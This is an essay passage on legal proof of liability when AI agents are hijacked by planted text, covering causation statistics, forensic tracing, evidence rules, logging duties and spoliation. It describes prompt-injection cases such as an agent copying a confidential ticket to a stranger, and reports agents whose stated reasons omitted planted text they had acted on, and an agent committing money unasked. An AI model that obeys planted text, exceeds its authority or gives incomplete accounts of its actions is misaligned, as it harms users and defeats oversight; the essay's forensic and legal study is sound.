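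Suppose an agent does the harmful act in 30 of 100 runs with the planted text and in 10 of 100 without it. About 20 of the 30 harmful runs are then due to the text, so the chance that the text caused any one of them is about 67%. The text must more than double the rate of harm before causation becomes more likely than not. American courts have used the same reasoning for drugs and chemicals, as the Ninth Circuit did in Daubert v. Merrell Dow (1995). For most planted text the difference in rates should be large, since an agent hardly ever copies a confidential ticket to a stranger unless instructed to.

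But a repeat can fail even if the text did cause the harm. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) reran the one suitable case from an earlier set of experiments with a simulated bank, twice with the suspect input and twice without, and the harmful act never recurred. If the text caused the harm in one run in ten, two repeats would both be harmless 81% of the time, so two harmless repeats are very weak evidence for a defendant. After the developer retires the model, even a long series of repeats can only suggest what the original would have done, because it has to use a different model.

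Access also limits what each side can prove. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) distinguishes investigators who can examine the model, those who have logs and can reach parts of the system, and outsiders who see only its behaviour. The victim of a leak usually starts as an outsider, while the developer and deployers they are suing have better access. The paper treats forensic results at every level of access as indicators, not automatic proof of cause, which is a sensible rule for expert witnesses too.

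### The agent's own explanation

Many agents record reasons for their actions, but those records can leave out planted text the agent has read. In experiments by Yun and colleagues, before each action the agents had to list the inputs they had relied on. In separate trials of published attack methods, four runs of one model ended in an unauthorised action after the agent had read planted text. Each time, the agent's list for the first such action left out the planted text, although in two of the runs the agent had cited it earlier. Four runs are too few to give a rate, but they show that an investigator can't rule out planted text just because the agent did not mention it.

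An agent's answer can also be accurate when it looks made up. When Lisichkin got the second agent to list its tools, the list included one for running commands, which the agent did not appear to have. Lisichkin then checked the settings and found that nobody had restricted the agent's commands.

AI tools that read the logs can also name a source that the evidence does not establish. Yun and colleagues gave two models 64 saved cases and asked which stored record an agent had cited. The agents cited inputs by short labels, and the researchers sometimes withheld the table that matched labels to records. Without it, the correct answer in 28 cases was that the evidence did not settle the matter. Claude Sonnet named a record in 26 of them, and 22 of those guesses were right. An ordinary accuracy score would count those 22 guesses as correct, but a witness who could not show the connection would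 be vulnerable under cross-examination. When the researchers supplied the table, both models gave more answers that the evidence supported, so a simple remedy is to store the table with the log.

Zheng and colleagues found that measuring a small open model's internal activity as it read a log often located the faulty step better than the model's written answer did. For one of the smallest models, the measurements were right 37% of the time and its best written answers 24%. What a model writes about a failure therefore doesn't fully reflect even the information it has processed.

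### Tracing an agent to its owner

Sometimes the victim does not know whose agent did the damage. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, but nothing in the traffic identified OpenAI. The connection became clear only when the two companies' investigations converged. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem, because the victim sees the harmful acts and the model's provider has the account details, but neither can match them alone.

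The researchers' solution is for an authorised investigator to put a distinctive signal in content the agent will read, note the time, and ask the provider to search its logs for the signal around then. If the agent's owner is not trying to hide, an unusual reference code is enough. If the owner rewrites everything before it reaches the model, the researchers use a combination of features that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a web page.

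With five such features, the method found 96% of marked conversations but also wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked ones, or about 150 if 10,000 were running. A stricter setting with nine features found 79% and wrongly matched 0.2%, or about 20. An owner who knew the list of possible features could also cut the share of marked conversations found from 96% to 19%. A match can help investigators decide where to look, but it should not decide a lawsuit by itself.

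The method covers only agents whose models run on a provider's servers, and the investigator must reach the agent while it is still active. In planted-content cases, it leads to the business whose agent was hijacked, which may be a defendant, but not to the attacker, whom the victim most wants to find. However, the researchers accept any long, unusual passage from the agent's input as a signal, so a provider could search for the planted text and identify every account whose agent had read it.

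To find the attacker, an American victim can sue an unnamed defendant and subpoena the host for the account's details. The Stored Communications Act generally stops email and messaging providers from giving a private litigant the contents of messages without a user's consent, but it allows them to disclose account details. English courts can order an innocent company that became involved in someone else's wrongdoing to identify the wrongdoer, under a rule from the 1974 Norwich Pharmacal case. Both methods may fail if the attacker used a stolen account and disguised their connection.

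### Shared formats and agent identities

Logs from two companies are useful together only if someone can match them. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for monitoring software, has extended its formats to AI agents. Each operation gets a start and end time, and all the operations in one job share a trace number, which a program can pass along when it calls another company's system. Srinivasan regards these formats as essentially the tracing infrastructure that liability analysis needs.

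The tracing formats advise software not to store the text of inputs and outputs by default, because it may be private. A company that follows this default will have a good record of when each step of the attack happened, but not of what the agents read or wrote. The trace number can also get lost between agents. A receiving company may start a new number for security reasons, and an agent that triggers another agent by posting a GitHub comment has no standard place to put the number.

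In February 2026 NIST announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, with identity and authentication as a core priority. Srinivasan reports that NIST's concept paper on agent identity considers how existing identity standards could apply when agents pass tasks to each other. Some of those standards can already record delegation. A credential in OAuth, the system behind many "sign in with" buttons, can name both the person who granted the authority and the program that uses it.

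In the Now Assist test, such a credential could have named the administrator and both agents, but not the attacker, because the attacker was an ordinary user who granted no authority and only supplied text in a ticket. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) says the key question is whether malicious content influenced a later tool call, its details or the agent's memory. A court could not determine that from identity standards, so it would still need the stored inputs.

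### Admitting the log as evidence

Getting a log into evidence is usually easier than interpreting it. Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever offers an item must present enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what they claim. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a witness do this by describing the system that produced the item and showing that the system gives accurate results. Since 2017, a written certificate from a qualified person can replace the witness. A certificate can also cover a copy whose hash value, a short fingerprint computed from the data, matches the original's.

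The forged history in the ADK case would pass this test, since the page did come from GitHub. A hash value computed after the forgery would prove only that nobody had altered the page since. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a Texas Law Review essay, discusses the criticism that the rule confuses authenticity with reliability. An October 2025 memo to the federal rules committee warned that abolishing the rule could have unintended effects on simple machine records.

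Hearsay is the other traditional obstacle. It is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true, and the rules count only statements by people. In United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a marker Google Earth had placed automatically at a set of coordinates was not hearsay. An agent's tool calls should not be hearsay for the same reason. The planted text is also not hearsay when a party offers it to show what the agent received.

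A reviewer's note that "I checked this" is a human assertion. A court can admit it under the hearsay exception for business records, which covers records that someone with knowledge made at about the time of the event, as a regular practice of the business, unless the other side shows that they are untrustworthy. A claimant often doesn't need the exception, because statements by a defendant's own employees about their work are generally admissible against the defendant.

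The hearsay rule does not cover an AI agent's explanation of its own conduct, because a program is not a person. But nobody can cross-examine the program, so the explanation has the weakness that the rule is meant to guard against. Proposed Rule 707 would address part of this problem. Machine-generated output that would count as expert opinion if it came from a human would have to pass the reliability test for experts, which requires sufficient data and reliable methods properly applied to the case.

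Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, and discussed the responses in May 2026. The committee then decided not to advance the rule. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), it planned a small conference for the autumn instead, and the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says the earliest the rule could take effect is more than three years away.

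The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF 2026) objected to the term "machine-generated evidence" because it literally covers a computer printout. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. Roth's phrase is the right one for agent logs because it covers a program's finding that the first agent caused the failure, but not a list of tool calls, which is only a record.

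Existing law already lets a party challenge an expert who relies on a tool to identify which step in a log caused the harm. In Daubert (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider a method's error rate, and a tool that picks the wrong step in most long logs has a high one. An expert could still use the tool to find a suspicious message, then prove its importance from the log itself.

English judges have generally presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters based on faulty records from the Post Office's Horizon accounting system. Few of them could show what was wrong with the system, and the victim of a hijacked agent could be in a similar position.

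### Privacy and cost

Storing everything an agent reads creates a second copy of customers' data that a thief can steal. In May 2025 a judge in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had chosen to delete. The order covered new conversations until that September. The court later required OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and users whose chats had nothing to do with the dispute had no real say.

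Companies can reduce the conflict by restricting who may open the full inputs and by deleting them after a fixed period unless an incident occurs. They can keep the hash values for longer, so that if someone produces the planted text later, an expert can check whether the agent read exactly that text. The EU's data protection regulation bars companies from keeping personal data longer than necessary, but a company may refuse to erase data it needs for a legal claim.

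Storing an agent's inputs is cheap. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent does 1,000 jobs a day, each with 20 model calls of 50,000 tokens. Each job then uses a million tokens, or about 4 megabytes of text, which adds up to 1,460 gigabytes a year. At two cents a gigabyte per month, keeping a full year's logs costs about $350 a year. Removing private details, controlling access and paying lawyers to read the logs would cost far more. A large deployer would therefore find it hard to cite storage costs as a reason for keeping no inputs, but could reasonably keep them for months rather than decades.

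### The EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. These rules were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the Parliament and the Council then both backed 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

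These duties will help only some victims of planted content. An agent that screens CVs would normally count as high-risk, but one that summarises help-desk tickets or labels pull requests probably would not. The Act also does not require most systems to log the full input. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs, since a victim often has years to sue and may discover a leak long after it happened.

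### The interaction log as the main evidence

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) would make the log the main evidence. (This Yao, at Stanford, did not work on AgentTracer.) Courts would look for where the agent departed from what the user had authorised, without trying to work out what a person was thinking or what happened inside a model. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and while he slept it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. The log would show that he had authorised the aim but had never seen the price.

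Yao's test has four questions. Does the log contain a human goal? Does a chain of steps connect that goal to the harmful act? Did the act fall within the agent's permissions? Did the agent take a high-risk action, such as one that cannot be undone, without asking?

In the Now Assist test, an administrator asked for a ticket to be handled, and no reasonable series of steps led from that request to copying someone else's confidential ticket. The agents had permission, and nobody confirmed the copying. Yao would probably classify this as "autonomous drift", which he compares to an employee's frolic, and shift liability from the user to the developer.

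That result misdescribes what happened, because a stranger had redirected the agent. Yao's framework focuses on users and developers, does not account for a hostile third party, and leaves records of communication between agents to future work. Courts could keep his method and also ask whose words first introduced the new goal. The answer would often lead them to the attacker, and then to whoever let a stranger's words reach an agent with such wide permissions.

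Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, offer a way to organise the same evidence. They would use an agent's pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intent, its ability to predict results as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety design as a stand-in for reasonable care. They would also graph how people, companies and AI systems affected one another, and use the graph to divide blame among developers, deployers and users. In their opening example, a user asks an AI for a report on market trends, and the AI creates other agents that copy protected material on a huge scale.

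The graph would suit a two-agent attack if it included the content author and the host. As with the phantom agent factors, a hijacked agent's pursuit of goals would be a poor guide to liability. The agent's safety design is more useful because it can be traced to choices that a deployer or vendor made. Each line between the two agents would also need a record to support it, since the graph cannot supply missing facts.

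### When the logs are missing

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic records. It applies if a party should have kept the data because it expected or was already involved in a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and cannot replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to cure the harm. The judge may tell the jury to presume that the data was unfavourable, or decide the case against the party that lost it, only if that party intended to deprive the other side of the data.

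A federal judge applied this rule to Google in 2023, in litigation over its Play Store. Google had let employees decide whether to keep their internal chats, which otherwise disappeared after 24 hours. The judge found that Google had intended to withhold evidence from the other side, and the jury was later told it could assume the lost chats were unfavourable to Google. A deployer that learned of an attack and let its agents' logs expire on schedule would be taking a similar risk. A victim should therefore write to every company in the chain as soon as possible and ask it to keep its logs, although a company that is not a party to the lawsuit often has no duty to keep them without a subpoena.

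The rule does not cover logs that never existed. This gives companies an incentive not to keep records, because records give claimants evidence, and without them a company can say that nobody knows what its agent did. Yao would treat missing or self-serving logs as evidence of a defective design, and would allow courts to draw adverse inferences or shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled the logging.

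Courts have eased the burden of proof when a defendant failed to keep a record the law required. In Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery (1946), the US Supreme Court allowed workers to prove unpaid hours by reasonable inference because their employer had not kept proper time records. In Public Health Trust v. Valcin (1987), Florida's highest court presumed negligence when a hospital's missing record of an operation prevented a patient from proving her case. The hospital could still rebut the presumption. The EU's new product liability directive creates a similar presumption when a supplier fails to disclose evidence after a court orders it to.

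American deployers mostly have no legal duty to log their agents' work, so the analogy is incomplete. A court could still treat the lack of a log as carelessness in itself, because an agent is hard to supervise without one. But the claimant would have to show that better supervision would have prevented the loss, and a log can help prevent a loss only if someone reads it in time.

A narrow presumption would be fairer. If a company could easily have recorded the messages between agents and did not, the court could presume that the request was what the claimant says it was. The company could rebut this with other evidence, and the claimant would still have to prove that the agent's permissions were carelessly set. The presumption should apply to whoever controlled the logging. If a dentist rents a booking agent, that would usually be the vendor.
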